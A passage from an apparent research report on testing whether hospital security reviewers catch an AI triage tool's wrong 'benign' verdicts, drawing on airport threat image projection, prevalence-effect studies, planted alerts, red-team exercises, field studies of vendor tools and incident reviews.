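If the verdict causes part of the problem, the tool could select the relevant evidence and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that chooses which features of an alert to display and shows how each supports or weakens the possible explanations, without recommending one. Thirteen people with no experience as security analysts classified four alerts with all the features shown and four with the assistant's selection. With the selection, accuracy rose from 65% to 87% and the time per alert fell by 24%.

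The gain was only 11 more correct answers out of 52 decisions, and seven of those came from false alarms. On alerts for attacks that the underlying AI tended to miss, the number correct rose only from 11 to 12 out of 13. Accuracy fell back to 65% when participants could also add features of their own choice, though this condition always came last, when they may have been tired. Singh and colleagues also report improvements for simulated analysts, but these were programs trained on the same kind of data, so the results are weak evidence of how people would perform.

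Stronger evidence for giving people more information comes from radiology. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight overall. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although the two partly rest on the same evidence. A security reviewer who makes that mistake will take the tool's agreement as strong confirmation even when both relied on the same incomplete log.

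For the alert about the 3 a.m. sign-in, contextual information could be the employee's travel bookings. The hospital could test its value by adding a fourth group to the design of the phishing trial. This group would see the bookings but not the verdict.

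## Planted test alerts in live operation

Analysts in an experiment know it is a test, and they usually see far more attacks than they would at work. The hospital can avoid both problems by planting test alerts with known answers in its reviewers' ordinary queue. Airports have tested baggage screeners similarly for at least twenty years.

### Fake weapons in real bags

Airport screeners inspect X-ray images of bags and send suspicious bags for a search. Real bombs and guns are so rare that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Threat image projection therefore adds a recorded image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and logs whether the screener notices it.

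Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied threat image projection at a European airport, where the software added an image of a prohibited item to about 2.9% of bags. Screeners who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and the screen immediately showed whether the item was a projection. If it was, they examined the bag again without it, in case there was also a real weapon. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe another message, which appears if a screener doesn't respond to a projected weapon in time. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

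### Rare targets are easy to miss

Projection also counters the prevalence effect, the tendency of people to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

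The effect also occurs with cyberattacks. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), participants did simulated office work on 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because automation that removes most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. They add that someone could deliberately put an opponent in this state. An intruder might set off thousands of harmless alerts before the real attack.

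People seem to demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose sharply, while their ability to tell targets from harmless clutter showed no consistent change. Professionals were no less affected than novices.

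Perhaps the best evidence from people at work comes from a breast-screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 normal ones to the service's ordinary workload over nine months. The cases had fictitious names and identity numbers, and nearly half came with earlier X-rays for comparison. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case, and together they missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory, where half the X-rays showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those seven were visible to a radiologist who expected to find cancer.

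The two settings also differed in other ways. But Evans and colleagues argue that people should have been more motivated at work, where the patients seemed real, and so should have missed less there.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reviews experiments in which wrong computer cues did more harm when targets were rare. The catch rate for mislabelled attacks may therefore be lower in a hospital where attacks are much rarer than in Microsoft's phishing trial, where it was 54%.

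### Reliability and validity

A test score is useful only if it is reliable and valid. It is reliable if the same person would get a similar score on another set of test cases, and valid if it reflects the ability that matters, which for screeners is finding real weapons. Buser and colleagues examined both using 1,199,838 test events from 728 screeners over four years.

Screeners get different projected images, some much harder than others, so a low score may just be bad luck. Reliability measures how much of the difference between people's scores is real:

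reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

At a reliability of 0.7, 70% of the variance in scores comes from real differences between screeners. To estimate it, Buser and colleagues randomly split each screener's test events into two sets and calculated how closely the scores on the two sets agreed. Longer tests are more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has:

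new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula fitted the airport's data well. About 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally 0.9, if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many events, according to the formula.

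These figures come from periods when screeners found fewer than 90% of the projected weapons on average. As scores rose over the four years, the number of events needed for 0.7 increased from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. When nearly everyone scores close to 100%, a test can't separate good screeners from very good ones.

To check the validity of the projection scores, Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. A projection score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half, which would take an average screener from 79% to roughly 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found weaker evidence, with a modest correlation in one data set and none in another.

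The airport's screeners found a larger share of projected weapons than of real ones, so the score ranked screeners better than it predicted how many real weapons they would find. Unrealistic images may be part of the reason. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that 34% of projected images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. A weapon might have a pale halo, float at an odd angle or appear to pass through the heel of a shoe. The share was 8% for weapons projected into bags and 65% for those projected onto loose items in trays. Less realistic images also tended to show the weapon from an angle that made it easier to spot.

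### From ranking people to proving a number

The hospital's claim G3 sets a minimum catch rate of 80%. The team's combined score and its margin of error matter more for this claim than the ranking of individuals.

Suppose reviewers catch 17 of 20 planted alerts, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 64% to 95%, so the result is consistent with either a poor team or an excellent one. If they catch 85 of 100, the interval narrows to about 77% to 91%, which still includes values below 80%. At the same catch rate, the lower end of the interval would reach 80% with about 250 planted alerts.

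A larger sample doesn't help if planted alerts are easier than the attacks the tool really misses, as projected weapons apparently were.

### Attack injection in a security operations centre

*SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to security operations centres. It borrows the idea from LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory that must also detect rare events without knowing how many occurred. The software keeps a library of recorded attack traffic, sorted by attack phase using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It combines recordings into a complete attack, adapts their addresses to the local network and feeds the result to a network sensor. The centre's own detectors then raise alerts as usual. Analysts don't know the type, time or target of the attack, and the software compares their report with the known answer.

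In a trial of the method, 124 students acted as analysts on a university department's real monitoring system, some with a good configuration and others with a deliberately poor one. The injected attacks revealed the difference between the two.

This seems to be the closest published work to a planted-alert programme, but it tested students in an experiment, not a working team. The injected attacks also came without verdicts from an AI tool, so the method would need to add them to test whether reviewers check the tool. No security team appears to have published results from planting wrong verdicts in its own live queue.

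### An attack with the wrong verdict

A planted alert has to combine a realistic attack with a plausible but mistaken "benign" verdict from the tool, because a reviewer who approves every verdict would pass most other tests.

| Planted alert | Verdict on screen | Reviewer who checks | Reviewer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | "Malicious" | Escalates it | Escalates it |
| Attack | None | Escalates it | Has nothing to approve |
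| Attack | "Benign" | Escalates it | Closes it |
| Harmless activity | "Malicious" | Clears it | Escalates it |

The second row measures whether analysts can recognise the attack by themselves. Only the third row tests the claim in G3. The first is still useful for measuring how often reviewers dismiss attacks that the tool has correctly flagged, and the fourth for testing whether they correct false alarms.

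In the planted version of the 3 a.m. sign-in, the tool labels the alert benign and explains that the employee is probably travelling. But the mailbox log shows that ten minutes after signing in, the user created a rule forwarding all mail to an outside address. Reviewers will escalate the alert if they search the mailbox log and close it if they read only the explanation.

### Where the cases come from

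The best alerts to plant are ones the tool itself got wrong. Engineers can replay recorded attacks through a copy of the tool and keep those it labels benign, along with the explanations it generates. G4 requires such errors anyway. More examples can come from the re-examined sample of closed alerts and past incidents.

Recordings from elsewhere need adapting. *SIR-Bench* (2026) offers a useful model, although it tests AI agents, not people. Its developers created 794 test cases from 129 anonymised incident patterns by carrying out the attacks under controlled conditions, so that each left a real trail of evidence. The hospital could do the same on a copy of its network.

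The tool may not make enough real errors for the test. If it misses 10% of attack alerts, engineers have to replay about 2,500 attack alerts to collect 250 errors. They could write some of the wrong verdicts themselves, as Microsoft did in its trial, as long as they score these separately. If reviewers catch a much larger share of the invented errors than of the real ones, only the real ones should count towards G3.

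Two or three experienced analysts should judge each test case before it is used, without seeing the verdict, from the logs that reviewers can open. If none of them recognises the attack, the case tests the logs more than the reviewer. The result still belongs in the safety case as evidence that human review can't catch that kind of attack.

### Making the test look real

Unlike an airport screener, an analyst can look for supporting evidence in other systems. If an alert mentions a forwarding rule that doesn't appear in the mailbox log, a careful reviewer will suspect a test or reasonably conclude that the alert is wrong. The planted records therefore have to appear everywhere a reviewer might search. Rosso and colleagues achieve much of this by feeding the attack in at the start of the pipeline.

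Analysts might recognise a planted alert because the account has no history before last week, or because its times always fall exactly on the hour. The hospital could maintain a few fictitious employees whose accounts sign in, send mail and open files for months before a simulated attacker takes one over. It should also spread tests across weekends, nights and busy periods, because tests planted only in quiet hours would miss a decline in detection that occurs only when analysts are busy. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) summarises a four-month field study in which screeners' hit rate fell during long sessions only when they had many images to inspect per minute.

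A realistic planted log entry might cause a response script to disconnect a real machine, or a tool that learns from analysts' decisions might train on the test as if it were a real event. The hospital needs a register of every planted record, which neither the tool nor the reviewers can read, so that engineers can keep these records out of automatic responses and training data.

### How often to plant

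The hospital employs about 14 reviewers to keep three on duty at all hours. The rate at which it plants test alerts determines how soon it can learn anything about the team and whether it can ever judge an individual reviewer.

| Planted alerts per day | Share of the queue | Time for the team to reach 250 | Time for each reviewer to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 8 months | Nearly 4 years |
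| 2 | 0.3% | 4 months | Nearly 2 years |
| 6 | 1% | 6 weeks | 8 months |
| 17 | 2.8% | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |

The last row is close to the airport's rate, but an airport can reuse about 1,000 weapon images because each one appears in a different bag each time. Analysts would remember a distinctive attack and talk about it, so the hospital can rarely reuse a case without changing it. Seventeen a day would require about 6,200 cases a year, and two a day about 730. Two a day seems a reasonable start because it gives a useful figure for the team within four months, though not a fair way to rank individuals.

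### Feedback, and attacks that look like tests

Once reviewers know about the programme, one of them may dismiss a real attack as a test. The procedure should leave no way to do this:

1. The reviewer escalates anything that looks like an attack, including a suspected test. There is no button for "this is a test".
2. Only after the reviewer has submitted the escalation does the software check it against the register.
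3. If it matches a planted alert, the software reveals the test and stops the escalation before it reaches the response team. The reviewer then checks the same account again without the planted records.
4. If it doesn't match, or the register is unavailable, the escalation goes ahead as real.

Evans and colleagues used a similar procedure, in which a radiologist learned that a case was planted only when trying to enter a final abnormal report. The second look in step 3 follows the airports' practice and covers the unlikely case that a real intruder is using the same account.

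Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who meet threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that there is no projection. A reviewer could similarly take "not a test" to mean "false alarm", so someone else should investigate every escalation that turns out not to be a test. The hospital should also stop planting test alerts during a major incident.

When a reviewer closes a planted attack, the software can wait until G1's one-hour limit has passed, in case the reviewer reopens it, and then show the log entry that would have exposed the attack. Giving feedback after every ordinary alert is probably a mistake. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, feedback on every trial was associated with a larger shift towards answering "no target", perhaps because most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. Feedback on planted alerts alone wouldn't keep reminding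 reviewers how rare attacks are.

### Objections

Reviewers could get a perfect catch rate by escalating everything, so the hospital also has to estimate the false-override rate from escalations that turn out to be harmless. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the tests. At the airport, average scores rose over four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. Managers can also inflate the scores by choosing easy cases, so the results should include how often experienced analysts recognised each attack without seeing the tool's verdict.

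Reviewing two planted alerts a day, at five minutes each, adds only ten minutes to about 50 hours of daily review. Preparing them takes longer. At an hour per case, 730 cases a year would take up nearly half of an engineer's working time.

Staff may resent hidden tests, especially if a week of low scores can reduce their pay. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, but at two planted alerts a day the hospital's individual scores would be too unreliable for that. The hospital can tell reviewers that the programme exists without saying when tests will come, much as the radiologists consented to theirs in advance. Reviewers may even welcome the programme. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which baggage screeners said that projection made their work more engaging.

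The objection that planting changes what it measures is harder to answer. If a tool handles 600 alerts a day, one in a thousand is an attack, and the tool misses 10% of attacks, it will wrongly label an attack "benign" about once every 17 days. Planting two attack alerts a day with wrong "benign" verdicts makes such errors 34 times as common. Reviewers who keep finding them will probably look harder and catch a larger share than they would without the tests.

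One reply is that the improvement is real as long as the planting continues. If so, the safety case should list the planting rate as an operating condition, like the number of reviewers on duty. The hospital can also vary the rate from month to month without announcing it. If the catch rate drops when tests are rarer, it is safer to use the lower figure.

Evidence that planting test cases improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised false alarms as well as detections. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each X-ray.

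Any benefit may also be limited to the kinds of attack the hospital plants. Becker and colleagues had students search for two rare letters, T and O, and planted extra targets among the ordinary trials. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes similar to the letter they had seen more often. The planted trials made up a quarter of the total, far more than a hospital would use, and letters are much simpler than intrusions. Still, reviewers who see a planted forwarding rule every week may start to look mainly for forwarding rules.

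The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar pattern across a much larger range of targets, the 78 illegal items in a screening game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The hospital can measure this weakness by reserving some kinds of attack for later tests. Each month it plants one or two kinds that reviewers have never seen in a test, and it reports the catch rate on these first encounters separately. That rate is a better guide to how reviewers would handle an unfamiliar attack than their average on familiar ones, although it covers only attacks that somebody at the hospital thought of.

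### Red-team exercises as the covert test

A red team is a group of specialists who attack an organisation with its permission, using real intruders' methods within agreed limits. In a planted-alert programme, a red-team exercise serves the same purpose as the airport's covert test. The team actually breaks into an account, so the logs are genuine, the detector raises an alert or misses the attack without intervention, the tool assesses any alert itself, and reviewers have no artificial records to recognise. If the hospital hires outsiders and lets them choose their methods, they may also use attacks that its own staff never thought to plant.

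Exercises produce few results, however. An attack alert tests G3 only if the tool wrongly labels it benign, so with a 10% miss rate, about 80 attack alerts would yield eight tests. Buser and colleagues had more than a thousand covert tests to check the airport's scores. A hospital that runs a few exercises a year can hope to detect only a large discrepancy.

Even eight mislabelled alerts from separate red-team intrusions can be enough to reveal a badly inflated score. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of planted alerts but only four of these eight. If their true catch rate were 85%, they would catch four or fewer only about 2% of the time. The hospital should stop relying on the 85% figure, find out how the four missed alerts differed from the planted ones, and add cases like the missed ones to its library.

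Red-team exercises also cover failures that planted alerts do not, such as an attack that no detector flags or an escalation that nobody answers. Covert tests at airports have the same advantage because they can include hand searches and pat-downs as well as X-rays.

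## Records, surveys and incident reports from working security teams

Planted alerts and red-team exercises test reviewers on attacks that the hospital arranges. The hospital's ordinary records cover all other alerts, and other organisations have published some of their own records. But for most of these alerts, nobody knows whether there was a real attack, so the records are much more useful for measuring speed, habits and agreement than for measuring missed attacks.

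### Three tools in daily use

The most direct field evidence on automatic closure comes from AACT, the Sophos classifier that learns from analysts' past decisions. Turcotte and colleagues report that it processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them. They estimate its miss rate at 1.36%, based on a sample of alerts that AACT would have closed but that Sophos sends to analysts.

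The 1.36% could be a miss rate, which is the share of alerts deserving investigation that were wrongly closed, or it could be the share of all closures that were wrong. A sample of closures is enough to estimate the second, but calculating a miss rate also requires the number of alerts that analysts did investigate. If 13% of the 3.1 million alerts deserved investigation, as in Sophos's historical data, a miss rate of 1.36% means about 5,500 wrong closures. If 1.36% of all closures were wrong, there were about 26,000. Turcotte and colleagues' definition of a false negative fits the lower number, but they don't give the sample size or explain how they weighted the sample. It represents every category of alert equally, so without weighting, rare categories would count for too much.

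Analysts may not have reviewed the sample blind either. AACT's screen normally shows them its score and the main reasons for it. If it did so for the sampled alerts, analysts saw a low score on each alert before deciding whether closing it would have been wrong.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, a Microsoft paper by three employees, compares incident resolution times at 89 organisations that adopted Security Copilot, the company's language-model assistant for analysts, with those at 88 similar organisations that didn't. The data cover 95,522 incidents over 180 days in 2024. Resolution time runs from when an analyst first opened an incident to when it was marked resolved.

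They then compared changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose incidents took 100 minutes at the adopters and 50 at the others. If the others' time rises by 20%, to 60 minutes, one would expect the adopters' time to rise by the same percentage, to 120. If it is 84 minutes instead, adoption is associated with a 30% reduction from the expected time.

The average time to resolve an incident fell by 30.13% from the third month after adoption, with no significant difference in the first two months. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and most alternative versions of the analysis fell slightly short of significance. A bigger budget could also explain the change, since an organisation that buys Copilot may hire more analysts at the same time. More importantly for a safety case, the study did not measure whether analysts resolved incidents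 correctly, so closing a real attack quickly by mistake would count as an improvement.

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts could ask anything. About 31% of the queries were about the meaning of commands found in logs, and 22% were requests to write or improve text. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

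Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and keep the final decision. The 4% is weaker support for this than it seems. GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour when asked only what a command did, so an analyst could get something close to a verdict without requesting one. The analysts were also volunteers using a separate chat window with no access to eSentire's internal systems, whereas a triage tool shows its verdict on every alert, whether or not the reviewer wants it. The study didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or whether they improved decisions.

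All three studies involve a company with an interest in the result. Sophos and Microsoft evaluated their own products, while eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the work by Singh and colleagues. In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues grade vendors' production evidence separately from peer-reviewed field trials. They found that only a small subset of the 87 core studies had either kind of evidence.

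### When the analyst's decision is the answer key

In operational data, the only record of which alerts came from attacks is usually an earlier analyst's decision, so an attack that both the analyst and the tool missed counts as a correct closure. This problem limits even careful, disinterested studies, and it also affected the CORTEX test.

Suppose 100 alerts come from real attacks and analysts recognise 80 of them. A tool trained on the analysts' labels flags 76 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Its recall is 95% measured against the labels but 76% measured against all 100 alerts, and no analysis of the labels alone can reveal the difference.

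The largest public collection of such data has the same problem. Freitas, Gharib and colleagues released GUIDE, a set of one million incidents from Microsoft's customers. The labels, which they call ground truth, are the customers' own triage decisions. GUIDE is useful for teaching a tool to imitate analysts, but a high score on it can't show that the tool catches attacks the analysts miss.

Chen, Long and Wang (2026) are more explicit about this limit in *REFINE*. Their system, tested at a large company's security operations centre, uses analysts' decisions to rewrite a language-model agent's triage instructions. They say the labels reflect the company's own priorities and tolerance for risk "rather than a universal ground truth". The right decision can also change over time. Once a firewall blocks a hostile address, analysts may dismiss alerts about it that they would have escalated a week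 earlier.

REFINE accepts a new set of instructions only if the agent misses none of the threats in a set of 100 past alerts. The agent met this condition for all four kinds of alert in the study. On later alerts, it caught every threat for three of the four kinds, but recall for the fourth fell to 0.807. Two of the sets used to select the instructions contained only eight and nine threats, so a perfect score on them was a weak safeguard. If no instructions pass, the system falls back to human triage. After deployment, a single miss found in a sampled check of closed alerts triggers a rewrite of the instructions. A hospital could copy both measures, though the second depends on the reviewer recognising the miss.

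Labels from outside the triage queue are stronger. At Sophos, customers report most mislabelled alerts, presumably because they know what their own staff were doing. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, compares a security operations centre's alerts with true attacks, in collaboration with the centre. It is the source of the earlier figure that about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, which counts only attacks that somebody discovered.

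### What the logs show about review

A hospital's logs record what reviewers did, but not which alerts were wrongly closed. Four measures are easy to collect, and each has an innocent and a worrying explanation. The figures in the table are invented.

| What the logs show | Innocent reading | Worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| The override rate fell from 3% to 1% | The tool makes fewer mistakes | Reviewers have stopped looking for mistakes |
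| Median time per alert fell from five minutes to two | The tool collects records that reviewers used to look up | Reviewers read only the tool's summary |
| Reviewers opened raw logs for 20% of alerts | They recognised the other 80% as routine | The tool's summary settled the other 80% |
| 70% of closures have the same recorded reason | Most of these alerts have the same harmless cause | Reviewers paste a stock phrase |

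An override rate can realistically fall either because the tool has improved or because reviewers trust it too much. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant built inside a working security operations centre and developed there for more than a year. The analysts became more comfortable trusting its output as they shaped its behaviour. Their changes may well have improved the assistant, but their trust could also have grown faster than its accuracy. The hospital can check by running the old and new versions of its tool on the same recorded attacks. If reviewers override the new version less and it is no better than the old one, excessive trust is more likely.

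For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance the most serious of five risks of language models. One manager expected people to skip a review because the tool had been working well, then keep skipping reviews until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted they didn't always verify a model's output, and the true number may be higher, since people tend to overstate how carefully they work. A change this gradual would be easier to see in each reviewer's figures over several months than in the team's average for one week.

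Recorded time per alert can be misleading because it can include breaks. In the eSentire data, two-question conversations had a median length of two minutes but an average of almost 16, probably because of interruptions. The median is therefore safer to use than the average. The shortest times are the most informative, since a reviewer who closes 40 different alerts in one minute almost certainly isn't reading each one carefully. Comparing kinds of alert can also help show whether a reviewer is still checking. A tool that saves time on lookups should save the most time on alerts that used to need many of them, while a reviewer who has stopped checking will probably speed up on every kind.

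Records of opened evidence are the most useful of the four because they can put an upper limit on the catch rate. In the planted 3 a.m. sign-in, for example, only the mailbox log shows that the intruder is forwarding mail. If reviewers open that log for 30% of the sign-in alerts that the tool labels benign, they can catch at most about 30% of such attacks, unless something else about real attacks prompts them to look. That would be enough to reject G3's 80% for this kind of attack without planting any alerts. A high rate of opening the log would be much weaker evidence that reviewers catch these attacks, since a reviewer can open a log without understanding it.

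A reviewer's written reason is weaker evidence of thought than it used to be, because the tool that the reviewer was supposed to check may have written it. More than a fifth of the eSentire questions asked GPT-4 to write or improve text, and one of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees said their centre uses a model to write incident reports. An assessor can look in the recorded reason for facts that the tool's explanation did not contain, such as the result of a search that the reviewer ran.

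### Blind second review

To find wrong closures, a second analyst has to review closed alerts without knowing how the first review ended. The analyst should see the alert and the raw records but not the tool's verdict, score or explanation, or the first reviewer's decision and reasons. If every alert in the batch had been closed, the analyst could guess the earlier decision, so the batch should also include escalated alerts and some known attacks. The known attacks also show what share of attacks the second analyst recognises, and the hospital needs that figure to correct its estimate.

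A month after an alert, threat intelligence may show that an address was malicious when nobody could have recognised it on the day. The second analyst can judge the alert twice, first using only the records available at the time and then using everything learned since. The first judgement is a fairer basis for assessing the reviewer, and the second gives a better estimate of how many attacks got through.

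When two reviewers disagree, either may be wrong. For *SIR-Bench*, a set of test cases for AI agents, one security engineer labelled each case and another reviewed the label. They agreed on 94.2% of triage decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even these experienced engineers, working on carefully prepared cases, sometimes disagreed, so a hospital should expect some disagreements to come from the second analyst's errors. A third person should settle each disagreement, again without knowing which analyst made which decision.

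A simple random sample would spend most of the effort on routine closures. The hospital can instead divide the closures into classes and review a larger share of the risky ones, then give each result a weight equal to the number of closures it represents. An invented year at the hospital shows the arithmetic:

| Class of closed alert | Closures | Reviewed | Weight | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
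|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical systems and administrators' accounts | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Alerts where a log search failed or returned nothing | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Everything else | 190,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 220,000 | 6,400 | | 3 | 18 |

The weighted estimate is 18 wrongly closed attack alerts in the year, whereas scaling up from three attacks in 6,400 reviews without weights would give about 103. If reviewers correctly escalated 180 attack alerts in the same year, the joint miss rate is 18 out of 198, or about 9%.

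The third row shows no attacks in 1,900 reviews, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with up to about 300 attacks among the 190,000 closures. A hospital that reviewed only the risky classes would learn nothing about the rest, and attackers would have good reason to make their alerts look routine.

Neyman allocation, a standard statistical rule for dividing a sample, can help to set the numbers. It makes the reviews in each class proportional to:

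closures in the class × √(*s* × (1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the expected share of closures in the class that are wrong. A class ten times as large as another but with one hundredth of its error rate gets about the same number of reviews. The rule gives the most precise estimate of the total number of wrong closures, but it gives a missed attack on a ventilator network the same weight as any other, so the hospital would add reviews where the harm would be greatest. The hospital would also have to start with a guess for *s*, which it could replace using the first few months of results.

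At five minutes each, 6,400 reviews take about 530 hours, or around a third of one analyst's working year.

### Who counted the alerts, and who paid

Vendors often justify triage tools with surveys of overworked teams. The figures tend to change as people repeat them. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* cites a 2023 report by Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting attacks, for an estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. In Vectra's survey of 2,000 analysts, 67% was the share of alerts, not incidents, that analysts couldn't deal with, out of an average of 4,484 alerts per team per day. One incident can produce dozens of alerts, so the share of incidents that nobody handles could be much smaller.

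A talk by Yang and colleagues quotes another survey, in which 51% of 2,303 security staff felt that their team was overwhelmed. The slides credit Forrester, a research firm. The sample size and percentage match a survey that Trend Micro, another security vendor, published in 2021. Both vendors sell products that they say reduce the burden, and both surveys recorded what people said about their workload, not counts from their systems. The overload may well be real, but these numbers are a poor basis for deciding how many reviewers a hospital needs, and the hospital's own alert queue is a better one.

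*99% False Positives*, an academic study by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21. Most of the alarms these practitioners called false positives had correctly detected the behaviour they were meant to detect, but that behaviour had a legitimate explanation. Recognising such alarms takes knowledge of the organisation, whether an analyst or a tool does the triage. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees, for example, had a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as stolen data.

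No survey with a published method appears to have counted the teams that let AI close alerts no person has opened, which is the most relevant number for automatic closure. Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees preferred assistance to automation, but one security chief had already deployed a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, where an account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. A sample of 25 volunteers can't establish how common this is. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, also note that vendors increasingly market autonomous tools while evidence about their use remains limited.

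Vendors publish their own success rates. Rapid7 (2025) announced an alert triage product with 99.93% "accuracy" in the title, but called the same number a "benign alert closure rate" in the text. Readers can't work out from either term what share of attacks the tool missed. Rapid7 also refers to more than eight trillion alerts a week, or about 13 million a second, presumably counting raw log records as alerts.

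### Three incidents and the hazard list

Investigations of real disasters start from known harm and work backwards, so they can reveal hazards missing from the hospital's list. None of the three incidents below involved a modern AI triage tool, but each exposed a weakness that such a tool would also have.

In late 2013, thieves stole the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), they moved the data to a server in Eastern Europe. Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014) quotes the committee's staff as finding that Target failed to respond to multiple automated warnings. Some were about malware being installed, and others about the route the attackers were preparing for the stolen data. The staff worked from public information,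 so their report isn't a forensic investigation.

Target said in March 2014 that its team had evaluated some of the activity and decided that it didn't warrant immediate follow-up. If so, the reviewers wrongly dismissed a correct alert. The hazard list has no row for this error, although Target's case shows that it can be extremely expensive. The probability models in G3 and G4 exposed the same gap.

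Ireland's health service, the HSE, had several warnings before criminals encrypted most of its computer systems on 14 May 2021. Hospitals across the country had to cancel appointments. PwC, a consultancy that the HSE commissioned to review the attack, traced it to a malicious spreadsheet that an employee had opened eight weeks earlier. On 31 March, antivirus software on that employee's computer detected two well-known attack tools but didn't block them, because it was set only to monitor. On 13 May, the HSE's security supplier emailed its security team about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the team asked for the servers to be restarted. None of the warnings led the HSE to open an investigation.

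Ireland's Department of Health was attacked at the same time. Its staff and the national cyber security centre investigated a warning on 13 May, and antivirus software and tools installed during that investigation stopped the encryption the next morning. The main difference between the two organisations was how people responded to warnings. The hazard list should therefore include an escalation that reaches somebody without the authority, time or knowledge to respond properly. Under G1's present wording, an attack counts as caught once a reviewer escalates it, so the HSE's failure could have appeared as a success in the hospital's statistics. The goal should require a suitable response to start within the hour.

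On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks, sent out a faulty update to its detection data. The update supplied 21 input values to code that expected 20, and the software crashed Windows when it tried to read the extra one. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some hospitals postponed procedures.

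The CrowdStrike failure is closest to the hazard list's entry for an automatic response that stops a vital service. But it involved no verdict and no decision to disconnect anything, so limiting the triage tool's permissions wouldn't prevent such a failure. A tool that only reads logs on a central server couldn't crash a ventilator's control computer this way, but many triage tools are part of a larger product that also installs software on each machine. The hospital should therefore list faulty updates as a separate hazard. The main safeguards are trying every update on a few unimportant machines first and keeping a tested way to return to the previous version.

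### The missing case

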